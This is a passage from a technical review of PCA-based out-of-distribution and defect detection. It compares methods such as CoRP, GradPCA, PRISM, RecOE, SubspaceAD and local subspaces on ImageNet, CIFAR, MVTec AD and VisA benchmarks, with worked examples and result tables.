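Shen and colleagues report 57.44% and Krumpl and colleagues report 84.23%, both using PCA-based errors on the penultimate features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The gap could come from differences in the OOD sets, the origin, the number of components or the network's weights.

The choice of OOD sets explains only part of the gap between plain PCA and Residual. Krumpl and colleagues included two very easy sets, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, on which Residual exceeded 99%. Without them, its average falls to 76.6%. But on the two OOD sets that both studies used, iNaturalist and Textures, plain PCA averaged 69.9% and Residual 92.3%, a gap of 22 points.

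The weights differ too. Shen and colleagues used PyTorch's standard weights, while Krumpl and colleagues used newer ones from TorchVision's second training recipe. Energy and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean help to show how much this matters, because neither score involves a PCA origin or a number of components. The table gives AUROCs for the shared OOD sets. For the earlier studies, the first row comes from Shen and colleagues and the other two from Guan and colleagues, who also used a publicly released ResNet-50.

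| Score | iNaturalist, earlier studies | iNaturalist, newer weights | Textures, earlier studies | Textures, newer weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA error or Residual | 51.98% | 90.28% | 87.79% | 94.38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.65% | 95.25% | 85.01% | 93.57% |
| Energy | 89.95% | 51.16% | 85.99% | 49.14% |

The Mahalanobis distance improved in almost the same way as the PCA-based error, by a very large amount on iNaturalist and a moderate amount on Textures. Energy fell from good to roughly chance level. Shen and colleagues' averages, 58.47% for the Mahalanobis distance and 79.52% for Energy, are also much closer to the earlier pattern than to the newer one. The weights are therefore the most likely cause of most of the gap.

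*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides independent evidence that training has such effects. It tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original network, then declined slightly as newer training recipes raised accuracy further. Some of these recipes, including TorchVision's second one, compress the features and push more of them close to zero. They also narrow the range of the largest logits, so those of ID and OOD images overlap more.

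This may explain why energy and PCA error moved in opposite directions. The energy score works when familiar images produce larger logits, and with the newer weights they apparently no longer do. If the lengths of ID and OOD feature vectors also became more similar, the cancellation that Guan and colleagues described would disappear, and the angle could separate the images. Neither study measured this directly.

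The origin and the number of components may also contribute to the gap. Krumpl and colleagues chose the number for Residual from 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, using each benchmark's validation procedure. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that detectors based on feature geometry were comparatively stable across training recipes, which is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to the weights. Image preparation could also matter, since Shen and colleagues' network classified 68.72% of ID images correctly, compared with 76.19% for the original ResNet-50. Computing both kinds of error with both sets of weights, using the same k and image preparation, would separate these causes.

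### Near and distant domains on features

Krumpl and colleagues' results on individual OOD sets show where the residual adds information beyond the classifier's confidence. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets for ImageNet.

| ID set | OOD set | Domain | Residual | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.44% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | Far | 90.76% | 89.94% |
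| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 44.58% | 78.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | Far | 66.23% | 77.57% |
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard | Near | 55.27% | 68.32% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | Near | 69.77% | 76.73% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | Far | 90.28% | 84.80% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 94.38% | 77.34% |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, features work clearly better than pixels. Residual reached 80.44% against CIFAR-100, whereas a normal distribution fitted to pixels reached 56% to 60% on a subset of the same images. But confidence beat Residual on every near-OOD set in the table. On ImageNet, Residual beat confidence only on distant images.

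Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual gave weak results on iNaturalist with a different network because it ignores which class an image resembles, and so cannot use the fine distinctions between similar classes. This explanation applies at least as well to near-OOD images. As with pixels, much of what distinguishes a new class from similar known ones probably falls inside the principal subspace.

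Some of the errors on SSB-Hard arise because the benchmark labels images of ImageNet classes as OOD. Krumpl and colleagues examined the OOD images that their own detector accepted most confidently and found many that clearly belong to an ImageNet class. One labelled "cruise liner" matches ImageNet's ocean liners, and one labelled "black olives" shows a pizza. NINCO's images were selected more carefully to avoid such overlap, but Residual still trails confidence by seven points on that benchmark.

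## Which extensions improve detection near the training domain?

PCA on network features still detects near-OOD photographs less well than the classifier's own confidence does. Four recent extensions address different causes of this gap. Kernel PCA replaces the flat subspace with a curved one, GradPCA fits PCA to gradients, PRISM adds earlier layers and a distance to the nearest class, and RecOE trains on outlier images. Only RecOE clearly outperforms other kinds of detector on these photographs, and it is also the only one that needs outlier images and retrains the network.

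### A curved boundary: kernel PCA

PCA perfectly reconstructs any mixture of the classes in its subspace, even one unlike the training data. Kernel PCA avoids this by mapping the features to a new space before fitting PCA. A flat subspace in the new space corresponds to a curved surface in the original one.

CoRP, the kernel method that Fang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three steps.

1. Scale the feature vector h to length one, as in CoP.
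2. Replace it with M numbers, √(2/M) cos(ωᵢᵀh + uᵢ). The entries of each ωᵢ are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 2γ, and each uᵢ is a random angle.
3. Fit PCA to these M numbers and use the reconstruction error as the score.

The numbers in step 2 are called random Fourier features. For two scaled vectors a and b, the dot product of their random features is approximately the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖a − b‖²). The kernel is 1 when a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If a vector is unlike all the ID vectors, its random features are therefore nearly perpendicular to theirs, and no mixture of the components can reconstruct them well.

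Suppose four ID classes have unit feature vectors that point north, east, south and west in a plane. PCA needs both dimensions to reconstruct all four, so every vector in the plane has zero error, including one that points north-east, halfway between two classes. After an exact Gaussian mapping with γ = 1, three components reconstruct the four classes perfectly, but the north-east vector has an error of 0.67. A vector 10° from north, which could be an ordinary member of that class, has an error of 0.23.

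The result depends on γ and on how the features are scaled. At γ = 0.1 the mapping is almost linear and the north-east vector's error is only 0.10, so modest variation outside the plane could hide it. If γ is very large, every new image maps to its own direction, and familiar and unfamiliar images have equally large errors. Fang and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel on unscaled features separated ID from OOD images very badly.

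In the extended 2025 version, Fang and colleagues give another reason for scaling. OOD vectors have a different mean from ID vectors because their lengths differ, and they argue that this makes the ID mean the wrong point for centring OOD vectors. That is hard to reconcile with the expected-error formula, in which a distance between the two means can only add to the average OOD error. The shorter length of OOD vectors is a more likely reason for plain PCA's poor results.

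Exact kernel PCA compares every pair of training images, which for ImageNet's 1,281,167 images means a matrix of 1.6 trillion entries. With random features, the computation needed to score an image depends on M, not on the number of training images. In the 2025 version, Fang and colleagues also try the Nyström method, which picks a limited set of training images as landmarks and describes each vector by its similarity to them. They choose more landmarks near the class boundaries, where the classifier is less confident, because they want to separate unfamiliar images rather than approximate the kernel equally well everywhere.

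Shen and colleagues tested CoRP on the same networks as CoP. CoRP's average AUROC was 93.80% on CIFAR-10 and 87.53% on ImageNet, which is 2.5 and 3.7 points higher than CoP's. On ImageNet, CoRP gained 5.9 points on iNaturalist and 5.2 on Places but none on Textures, where CoP had already reached 98%. Shen and colleagues also divided the OOD sets for ImageNet by distance, and CoRP's AUROC was 93.75% on the far sets and 81.33% on the near ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, CoRP also accepted 67.85% of near-OOD images (its FPR95).

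### Where kernel PCA ranks across networks

The benefit of a reconstruction error depends on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first posted in November 2025, compared 22 scores on two main kinds of network. One was VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch. The other was a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. The four ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet. For each ID set, the paper sorted six OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from it in CLIP's feature space. It then used rank tests to find the scores that did not differ significantly from the best one.

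On the ViT, plain PCA error was among the leading scores for near OOD sets, though no single kind of score dominated there. Kernel PCA error was among the leaders at middle distance for three of the four ID sets, and Residual and ViM were among the leaders for far OOD sets. On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit led most often for near sets, while scores based on class means or decision boundaries led most often for more distant ones. Neither kernel nor plain PCA error was prominent on VGG-13.

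The comparison relates this difference to neural collapse. VGG-13's features cluster tightly around their class means, which line up with the weights of the final layer, so distances to means and boundaries describe them well. The fine-tuned ViT's features are much less collapsed and keep variation from pretraining, and reconstruction errors did better on such features.

These rankings provide little evidence about the hardest cases. The six OOD sets are house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes, so "near" means the nearest of several fairly distant sets. The comparison didn't use either CIFAR set as OOD data for the other, and it ranks scores by a measure of accepted errors averaged over thresholds rather than by AUROC.

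One of its smaller experiments fitted a separate subspace to each class, rather than one to all ID images, and reconstructed each feature vector from the subspace of the class that the network predicted. This outperformed plain PCA error in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on ViTs. A likely reason is that a subspace fitted only to horses lacks the components needed to reconstruct a mixture of a horse and a deer.

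### PCA on gradients

The penultimate features of a new class can overlap with those of a known one, as with the dogs and cats in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies PCA to gradients. An image's gradient lists how fast the network's output would change with a small change in each weight. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, each entry of the gradient is one input value times the output's sensitivity to one of the layer's results. The gradient therefore depends on both the layer's input and how the rest of the network uses the layer's results.

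A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so the full covariance matrix of its gradients would have some 650 trillion entries. GradPCA avoids computing this matrix by relying on the fact that, in trained classifiers, the gradients of two images are strongly correlated if the images belong to the same class and only weakly correlated otherwise. The average gradients of the classes therefore span nearly the same subspace as the gradients of all the images.

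1. Reduce the network's output to a single number. (The paper describes the default as the largest logit in one place and the average logit in another.)
2. Compute the average gradient of each class and subtract the overall average.
3. Apply PCA to these class averages and keep 99% of the variance.
4. Score a new image by the share of its centred gradient's length that lies inside the subspace.

Step 3 uses the same shortcut that Turk and Pentland used for faces, so with 1,000 classes it needs only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The default version also uses only the weights of the last hidden layer. The score in step 4 is the cosine of the angle θ between the gradient and its projection, so a low score marks an image as OOD. As with Guan and colleagues' normalised error, the length of the gradient does not affect the score.

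Seleznova and colleagues prove that such a score can sometimes guarantee that an image is OOD. If the ID vectors span exactly C dimensions, any image whose vector lies partly outside that subspace must be OOD, provided the mapping from images to vectors is continuous there. When the covariance matrix is only an estimate with an error of at most ε, the guarantee requires

cos²θ < 1 − 2ε/(λ_C − ε),

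where λ_C is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix. If ε is a tenth of λ_C, an image with cos²θ below 0.78 is certainly OOD. For a real network nobody knows ε, so the threshold still has to come from held-out images. The guarantee also works in one direction only. An unfamiliar image whose gradient lies inside the subspace passes as familiar, and a near-OOD image is the most likely to have such a gradient.

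On a pretrained ResNet with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, GradPCA had an average AUROC of 94.01% over six OOD sets, compared with 92.57% for Guan and colleagues' method and 95.38% for CoRP. The OOD sets were house numbers, textures and scenes, so GradPCA's score is for domains far from the training data. GradPCA was more consistent than its competitors across six benchmarks, with the highest average AUROC and a top-three rank in almost all of them. The benchmarks used a pretrained network and one trained from scratch for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

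Pretraining made a larger difference than the choice between these methods. The two CIFAR-100 networks had similar accuracy, but the distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 92.19% with the pretrained network and 83.89% with the other. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 90.71% to 83.72%, while that for the energy score hardly changed (85.51% and 84.26%). The networks also differed in size, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern agrees with the ViT results above. This is a good reason to start from a pretrained network when using a subspace or distance method.

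### Several layers and a class-conditional distance: PRISM

Plain feature PCA uses a single layer and ignores where an image lies inside the principal subspace. PRISM (Krumpl et al., September 2026) addresses both limitations. For a ResNet, it averages each channel of the four main stages' outputs over the image, scales each of the four resulting vectors to length one, and joins them into a single vector with 960 entries for a ResNet-18 or 3,840 for a ResNet-50. PCA with 512 components then splits this vector into a part inside the subspace and a residual.

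PRISM scores an image by multiplying its squared reconstruction error by its squared Mahalanobis distance, within the subspace, to the nearest class mean. All classes share one covariance matrix. Multiplying the two measures requires no weight to balance them and no OOD images for tuning, but a small factor can cancel a large one. For example, an image twice as far as usual from its nearest class mean, with half the usual reconstruction error, gets an ordinary score. Krumpl and colleagues also tried adding the two measures after putting them on a common scale. This gave an average AUROC of 93.24%, compared with 93.47% for the product, so the rule for combining them matters little.

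The two measures are useful in different domains. The table gives the AUROC averaged over near, far and extreme OOD sets.

| Score | ImageNet | Medical images | Industrial images | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance inside the subspace | 89.94% | 91.42% | 95.21% | 92.19% |
| Residual alone | 76.39% | 95.72% | 93.82% | 88.64% |
| Product | 89.88% | 94.86% | 95.67% | 93.47% |

On ImageNet, adding the residual does not improve the AUROC, but it lowers the FPR95 from 38.62% to 35.83%. On medical images, the residual alone performs better than the full method. The product is mainly a safeguard for users who do not know which kind of deviation to expect.

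The number of components had little effect on the average AUROC, which was 93.11% with 128 components, 93.50% with 256, 93.47% with 512 and 93.04% with 768. The effect was larger on medical images, where AUROC dropped from 95.24% with 256 components to 93.47% with 768. Detection on these images depends mostly on the residual, and a larger subspace leaves the residual fewer directions. For a ResNet-18, 768 components leave only 192 of the 960 directions.

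Scaling each layer's vector matters far more. Without it, the average AUROC fell to 87.87%, because layers with large values dominate the joined vector. PCA itself contributes less than you might expect from the method's name, since a Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector without PCA reached 92.81%.

The next table shows PRISM's results on near-OOD images. The last column gives the best result among the other detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, excluding one that needs OOD images for tuning.

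| ID images | Near-OOD images | Residual, one layer | PRISM | Best other detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 80.44% | 88.38% | 89.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 44.58% | 70.59% | 79.29% |
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard | 55.27% | 68.82% | 75.47% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 69.77% | 83.39% | 86.43% |
| Tissue samples | Tissue samples from other domains | 65.77% | 76.23% | 83.20% |
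| Endoscopic video | Other surgical videos | 76.99% | 85.37% | 76.49% |
| Brain MRI | Lesions, tumours and CT scans | 96.53% | 99.94% | 99.63% |

PRISM improves on the single-layer residual in every row, often by more than ten points. But it does not lead on any of the photograph sets, and with CIFAR-100 as the ID set it is about eight points behind the classifier's confidence. Early layers record colours and textures, which change with a new instrument or scanner but are much the same in a new class of photograph as in the known classes. So for these photographs, the early layers probably add more noise than information.

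Using OOD examples to choose layers is risky. The detector left out of the table uses such examples to learn a weight for each layer. It averaged 98.41% on the medical tasks, well above PRISM, but only 54.41% on ImageNet. These weights also changed substantially with the OOD set used for tuning, even between SSB-Hard and NINCO.

### A second subspace for outliers: RecOE

PCA fitted to ID images alone cannot reveal the direction in which unfamiliar images differ, so the score adds up noise from thousands of irrelevant directions. RecOE, which Shen and colleagues published in November 2026, gets information about that direction from auxiliary outliers, images that are known not to belong to the ID classes. Training a network on such images is called outlier exposure. RecOE fits one subspace to the ID features and another to the outliers' features, all scaled to length one. Each subspace has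 its own centre. If E_in and E_aux are an image's squared reconstruction errors from the two subspaces, the score is

E_in − E_aux,

which is high for images that resemble the outliers more than the ID images. (Shen and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

Taking the difference removes much of the noise. If both subspaces had the same centre and c were the centred feature vector, its squared length would appear in both errors and cancel, leaving

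E_in − E_aux = ‖U_auxᵀc‖² − ‖U_inᵀc‖².

Directions outside both subspaces then have no effect on the score. In the earlier model with 3,000 discarded directions, a shift that added 50 to the squared error gave an AUROC of 67%. Suppose both subspaces contain the 72 leading directions and the second also contains 64 of the other 3,000. If the shift is along one of those 64, the AUROC rises to about 99%. If it is not, the AUROC falls to 50%, below the 67% achieved without outliers. The method therefore depends on outliers that differ from the ID images in the same way as the images it must detect.

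RecOE also retrains the network so that the two kinds of image become easier to separate. Besides the usual classification loss, training minimises the error of each image in its own subspace and penalises an image whose error in the other subspace is below a margin m:

Σ_ID [E_in + max(0, m − E_aux)] + Σ_outliers [E_aux + max(0, m − E_in)].

A small extra term discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. For ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set the margin m to 5. A centred vector of this kind has a squared length of at most 4, so no image reaches the margin, and training keeps increasing the errors in the opposite subspace as far as possible. On CIFAR-10, where m is 0.5, removing the margin penalty lowered the average AUROC from 98.68% to 94.57%.

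The table shows the results for ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ scales the features to length one before computing the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. VPC and PFS retrain the network with outliers.

| Method | Retrained with outliers | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoRP | No | 93.75% | 81.33% | 67.85% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 94.78% | 81.51% | 71.16% |
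| PFS | Yes | 85.62% | 80.92% | 68.16% |
| VPC | Yes | 87.10% | 82.30% | 63.25% |
| RecOE | Yes | 93.60% | 88.51% | 41.18% |

On far-OOD images, RecOE does slightly worse than the two methods that do not change the network, but on near-OOD images it does seven points better. At the usual threshold, it accepts 41% of near-OOD images as in-distribution, while the other two methods accept about 70%.

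The comparison with CoRP and Mahalanobis++ is not quite equivalent, because those two used a network that classified 68.72% of ID images correctly, while RecOE's retraining raised accuracy to 75.69%. But VPC and PFS also had about 76% accuracy and gained little or nothing on near-OOD images, so neither better classification nor outlier exposure alone explains RecOE's lead.

On ImageNet's four standard OOD sets, most of the improvement comes from reshaping the features by retraining the network. With the network frozen and only the two subspaces fitted, the average AUROC was 88.18%, almost the same as Mahalanobis++ at 88.14%. Retraining the whole network raised it to 91.06%. A version trained and tested with only the ID subspace reached 90.58%, so the second subspace added only about half a point. Shen and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for near-OOD images, where the second subspace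 may matter more.

Retraining takes about 4,350 seconds per pass through the data on two consumer graphics cards, or nearly five hours for the four passes used. Fitting only the subspaces takes about a tenth as long. Finding suitable outliers may be the harder requirement, especially in fields such as medicine where images are scarce.

The outliers for ImageNet came from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. SSB-Hard also comes from ImageNet-21K, so if it was one of the near-OOD sets in this test, part of the gain may come from training on classes in the test. The results on individual far-OOD sets also suggest that the choice of outliers matters. RecOE reached 98.39% on iNaturalist's plants and animals, nine points above CoRP, but only 88.80% on Textures, nine points below CoRP. ImageNet-21K has many classes of plants and animals, but few of its photographs resemble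 close-ups of surfaces.

Shen and colleagues also tried a narrower source of outliers, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID, 800 other ImageNet classes as outliers, and the same four OOD sets for testing. RecOE's AUROC was 80.78%, compared with 85.78% for ordinary outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes. But RecOE's FPR95 was also lower, at 63.57% against 69.17%. RecOE must therefore do worse at stricter thresholds, because it ranks more OOD images among the most familiar-looking ones. In this test, RecOE is still the better choice for someone who needs to accept 95% of ID images, but ordinary outlier exposure is better for someone who can tolerate rejecting many of them.

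## Can PCA find a small defect in a familiar object?

A photograph of a scratched metal nut is about as close to the training domain as an OOD image can be, because the object and camera are the same as in the ID images and most of the pixels look normal. PCA on whole images often misses such defects. But in 2026, a linear PCA detector fitted to photographs of a single undamaged nut reached an AUROC of 100% on defective nuts, without using outlier images or retraining the network.

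Most tests of small-defect detection use two collections of photographs, MVTec AD and VisA. MVTec AD covers 15 kinds of manufactured object and material, and VisA covers 12 kinds of object, including circuit boards and macaroni. Each detector learns one kind at a time from defect-free examples, then has to tell new defect-free examples from defective ones.

### Why averaging hides a defect

Suppose PCA reconstructs a grey image of 128 × 128 pixels, and noise leaves an error with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels at each pixel. A stain shifts the error by another 10 levels throughout a square of 10 × 10 pixels. The stain adds 10,000 to the image's expected total squared error, but noise alone makes that total vary with a standard deviation of about 18,100, so the AUROC is only about 65%. Averaging the signed errors inside the square reduces the noise to 1 level and leaves the shift at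 10, which is ten standard deviations from zero.

*Proximally Sensitive Error for Anomaly Detection and Feature Learning* presents a detector that fits PCA to the pixels of normal images. To score a new image, it subtracts the PCA reconstruction, blurs the signed differences with a Gaussian filter, squares them and takes the largest value. Compared with ordinary squared error, this raised average precision from 0.66 to 0.73 on MVTec AD, and from 0.43 to 0.84 on portraits in which sunglasses or a scarf covered part of the face. Tuning the detector used five labelled examples per class.

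Blurring the errors does not help when PCA reconstructs the object poorly. The faces were all aligned, but the screws and hazelnuts in MVTec AD lie at different angles, and PCA on pixels could not model that variation. The detector also did badly on cables because it worked on grey images, and many cable defects are swapped wires of different colours. Blurring can also hide a thin scratch that has a bright edge beside a dark one, because a filter wider than the scratch cancels most of the positive and negative errors.

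*FRE* (Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) applied PCA to the features of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. It flattened the whole grid of features from one layer into a single vector per image and used the length of the residual as the score. With EfficientNet-B5 and the full set of defect-free training images, the average AUROC on MVTec AD was 98.4%. Fitting PCA took about seven seconds per category on a CPU.

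Each entry of the residual belongs to a position in the grid, so the same calculation also maps the defect. Middle layers gave the best maps. In a ResNet-50, the standard measure of overlap between map and defect was 92.5% for the second of four stages and 71.3% for the last, whose features describe content well but position poorly.

### Fitting PCA to patches

A PCA fitted to whole feature grids needs many images, because n centred images span at most n − 1 dimensions. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) avoids this limit by treating each small patch of an image as a separate data point. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs, and leaves its weights unchanged.

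1. Resize each sound image to 672 × 672 pixels and make 30 rotated copies.
2. Compute 1,536 features for every patch of 14 × 14 pixels, averaging over seven middle layers of the network.
3. Fit one PCA to all the patches and keep 99% of the variance.
4. Compute the squared reconstruction error of each patch in a new image.
5. Average the largest 1% of these errors to score the image.

An image has 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches, so one defect-free image and its rotated copies supply 71,424 vectors. These are far from independent, but they are enough to estimate a 1,536 × 1,536 covariance matrix. Rotated copies can hurt detection where orientation matters. Lendering and colleagues leave them out for transistors, because a rotated transistor is itself a defect. With one defect-free image, including the rotations lowered the transistor AUROC from 96.6% to 89.1%.

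Averaging only the largest patch errors keeps defect-free patches from diluting a small defect's effect on the score. Averaging the largest 5% of pixel errors does the same for retinal scans. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) compared several cut-offs using a similar detector with a smaller DINOv2 network. With four defect-free images per category, the AUROC on four VisA categories was 91.0% for the top 0.5% of patches, 88.1% for the top 5% and 90.4% for the single worst patch.

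The table gives the AUROC that Lendering and colleagues report for SubspaceAD and four other methods. PatchCore and AnomalyDINO store patch features from images of undamaged objects and measure how far each patch feature of a test image is from the nearest stored one. WinCLIP and PromptAD use CLIP to compare images with text descriptions of undamaged and damaged objects.

| Method | MVTec AD, 1 image | MVTec AD, 4 images | VisA, 1 image | VisA, 4 images |
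| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCore | 83.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% | 85.3% |
| WinCLIP | 93.1% | 95.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| PromptAD | 94.6% | 96.6% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| AnomalyDINO | 96.6% | 97.7% | 87.4% | 92.6% |
| SubspaceAD | 97.1% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 94.7% |

Much of SubspaceAD's lead probably comes from its network. It uses the largest DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion weights, while the usual version of AnomalyDINO uses one with 22 million. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) ran PatchCore on the same large network and found it only 0.4 to 1.6 points behind SubspaceAD on VisA. Thai and Nguyen compared PCA with a nearest-neighbour search on identical features from the small network. With one defect-free image, PCA was 1.1 points worse on MVTec AD and 1.9 points better on VisA. PCA's clearest advantage was storage, since it needed about 0.1 megabytes per category and the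 nearest-neighbour search needed 2.

When only one defect-free image is used, the results also depend on which image is chosen. Pröll and Hegenbart repeated the SubspaceAD test with ten random choices of image and measured averages of 96.0% on MVTec AD and 92.6% on VisA, slightly below the original figures. In the original test, the scores for the MVTec AD capsules had a standard deviation of 11 points across five runs.

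The AUROC hardly changes when PCA retains between 95% and 99% of the variance. At 100%, it drops to 45.6% on MVTec AD and 35.3% on VisA with one image. A PCA that keeps every direction has no residual apart from rounding error, so the detector would fail at this setting wherever the defects appeared. The drop is therefore not evidence that defects appear mainly in the residual, although Lendering and colleagues take it as confirmation.

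They also fitted ordinary PCA to all the unlabelled test images of a category, including defective ones. Despite this contamination, the AUROC was 96.6% on MVTec AD and 94.1% on VisA. Most patches of a defective object have no defect, so the share of outlying patches is much smaller than the share of defective images. Fitting PCA to all the clean training images gave 99.2% and 98.2%. Contamination may account for part of that gap, but the two fits also used different images.

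### Why one subspace accepts too much

A single subspace has to reconstruct every part of an object, so it reconstructs a variation everywhere, even if that variation is normal in only one part. Suppose three numbers describe each patch of a circuit board. Half the patches show solder pads, which average (5, 0, 0) and vary only in the second number. The other half show bare board, which averages (−5, 0, 0) and varies only in the third. Both variances are 9.

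The total variances along the three directions are 25, 4.5 and 4.5, so PCA needs all three to keep 99% of the variance. A defective patch of bare board at (−5, 6, 0) therefore has zero reconstruction error, because it deviates along a direction in which pads vary. Separate subspaces for bare board and pads need only one direction each. The patch is 6 units from the bare-board line and 10 from the pad line, so its error from the nearest subspace is 6.

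The general rule is the law of total covariance. If group g contains a share w_g of the patches and has mean μ_g and covariance C_g, the covariance of all the patches is

C = Σ w_g C_g + Σ w_g (μ_g − μ)(μ_g − μ)ᵀ.

In the example, the first sum gives the two variances of 4.5 and the second gives the 25. Differences between the means of G groups can add at most G − 1 directions. Pröll and Hegenbart found that a single subspace needed about 940 directions to keep 99% of the variance, while the median for 128 local subspaces was about 312. The group means can account for at most 127 of the extra directions, so most must come from groups that vary in different ways.

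Their detector, LocalSubspaceAD, uses k-means clustering to sort the patches into 128 groups with similar feature vectors. It then fits a PCA to each group and scores each new patch by its smallest squared reconstruction error across all the subspaces. The next table compares it with SubspaceAD on the same DINOv2 features. Real-IAD is a third collection of industrial parts.

| Collection | One subspace, 1 image | Local subspaces, 1 image | Average gain over 1, 2 and 4 images |
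| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVTec AD | 96.0% | 97.3% | 1.2 points |
| VisA | 92.6% | 94.0% | 1.4 points |
| Real-IAD | 88.6% | 90.9% | 1.8 points |

The average improved for every random choice of defect-free images. On VisA, the gain was 2.8 points for circuit boards and 2.0 for photographs of several objects, such as candles or macaroni. For single objects, the AUROC fell by 0.7 points from an already high 97.6%. These results fit the explanation, since a uniform object has fewer conflicting kinds of variation to separate.

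Two further tests partly support it. When all the groups shared one set of directions and kept only their own means, the AUROC was almost the same as with a single subspace, so the gain depends on the separate directions. But when Pröll and Hegenbart assigned patches to groups at random, the detector still achieved half or more of the gain in AUROC on VisA, although it located defects no better than SubspaceAD overall. Some of the gain therefore doesn't come from separating different parts of the object.

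Using too few groups can make detection worse than using a single subspace. On VisA, the AUROC was 94.1% with one subspace, 91.8% with two, 94.4% with 16 and 95.6% with 64. Large groups can differ greatly in the number of directions they need, and the subspace with the most directions can reconstruct almost any patch. Taking the smallest error then favours that subspace whether or not it matches the patch.

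Local subspaces failed for another reason in *Unlocking Dense Vision Foundation Models for Training-Free Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Liu and Xu, 2026). Fitting 12 of them to features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, lowered the average AUROC by 2.87 points. In these features, 32 of 1,024 directions held 81.2% of the variance and mostly encoded a patch's position in the image. Clustering therefore grouped patches by position instead of content, and a defect-free object that had moved could get a large error.

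Liu and Xu estimated the positional directions from 12 images without objects, such as plain grey fields and smooth gradients. After they removed these directions, local subspaces raised the AUROC by 0.77 points. Pröll and Hegenbart reported gains on DINOv3 without this step, but they used 128 groups and kept the network's layers separate. Twelve groups may be too few, since on VisA the benefit appeared only at about 16.

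### Changes in lighting

The benchmarks so far use photographs of sound and defective objects taken under similar conditions. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested SubspaceAD on MVTec AD 2, a newer collection with lighting that the fitting images did not include, and measured an AUROC of 70.9%. SubspaceAD scored 73.6% on AeBAD-S, which changes the background, lighting and viewpoint, but 98.1% on VisA. The collections also contain different objects and defects, so the change in conditions may not explain the whole drop.

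Their correction uses up to eight images from the new conditions that someone has checked for defects and found none. At each patch position, the differences among eight images span at most seven directions, and the correction removes deviations along those directions from all the features. The AUROC rose to 85.8% on MVTec AD 2 and 88.1% on AeBAD-S, but hardly changed on VisA. For a PCA detector, this is much like adding up to seven directions to the subspace at each position, so the detector can't detect a defect that lies along them.

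### Setting an alarm from a few images

An inspector also needs a threshold. Thai and Nguyen studied whether a few sound images can provide one. Their detector leaves out each of the k sound images in turn, fits PCA to the rest and scores the omitted image. A conformal rule then compares the score of a new image with these k scores:

p = (1 + number of the k scores at least as large as the new one)/(k + 1).

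The detector raises an alarm if p is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate. Since p is never below 1/(k + 1), a detector with four defect-free images can't raise an alarm if the rate is set below 20%. A new defect-free image from the same source as those four is equally likely to take any of the five ranks, so it has the highest score one time in five. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 defect-free images.

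The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same between fitting and testing. Thai and Nguyen kept the fitting images clean, altered the test images slightly and set the false-alarm rate to 20% with four sound images. On MVTec AD, the detector wrongly flagged 34.1% of sound images after added noise and 33.6% after JPEG compression, compared with about 22% after blurring or a change in brightness. The rates on VisA were between 13% and 15%. With eight sound images, the rule should have flagged at most 11% of sound test images on MVTec AD, but it flagged 28.1% of the noisy ones.

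Another approach is to use defect-free images of other products. Thai and Nguyen prove a limit on how much this can guarantee for a new kind of product. In the worst case, the detector flags every defect-free image of some products and no defect-free images of the rest. If 20% of all products trigger these false alarms, the probability that n randomly chosen products include none of them is 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for n = 13 and 4.4% for n = 14. Concluding with 95% confidence that the average false-alarm rate is at most 20% therefore requires at least 14 products without a false alarm. The minimum is 29 products for a rate of 10% and 59 for a rate of 5%.

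More photographs of the same products do not help, because the uncertainty is about unseen products. The method Thai and Nguyen tested needs even more products, at least 60 for a rate of 20%. After using some products to construct the threshold, they had only three or four left to check it, so all 960 configurations returned a threshold that never raises an alarm. Stronger assumptions about how products differ could reduce the number of products needed, but would need their own justification. A factory that can photograph a few hundred defect-free examples of its own product can avoid the problem by ranking held-out images to choose the threshold.

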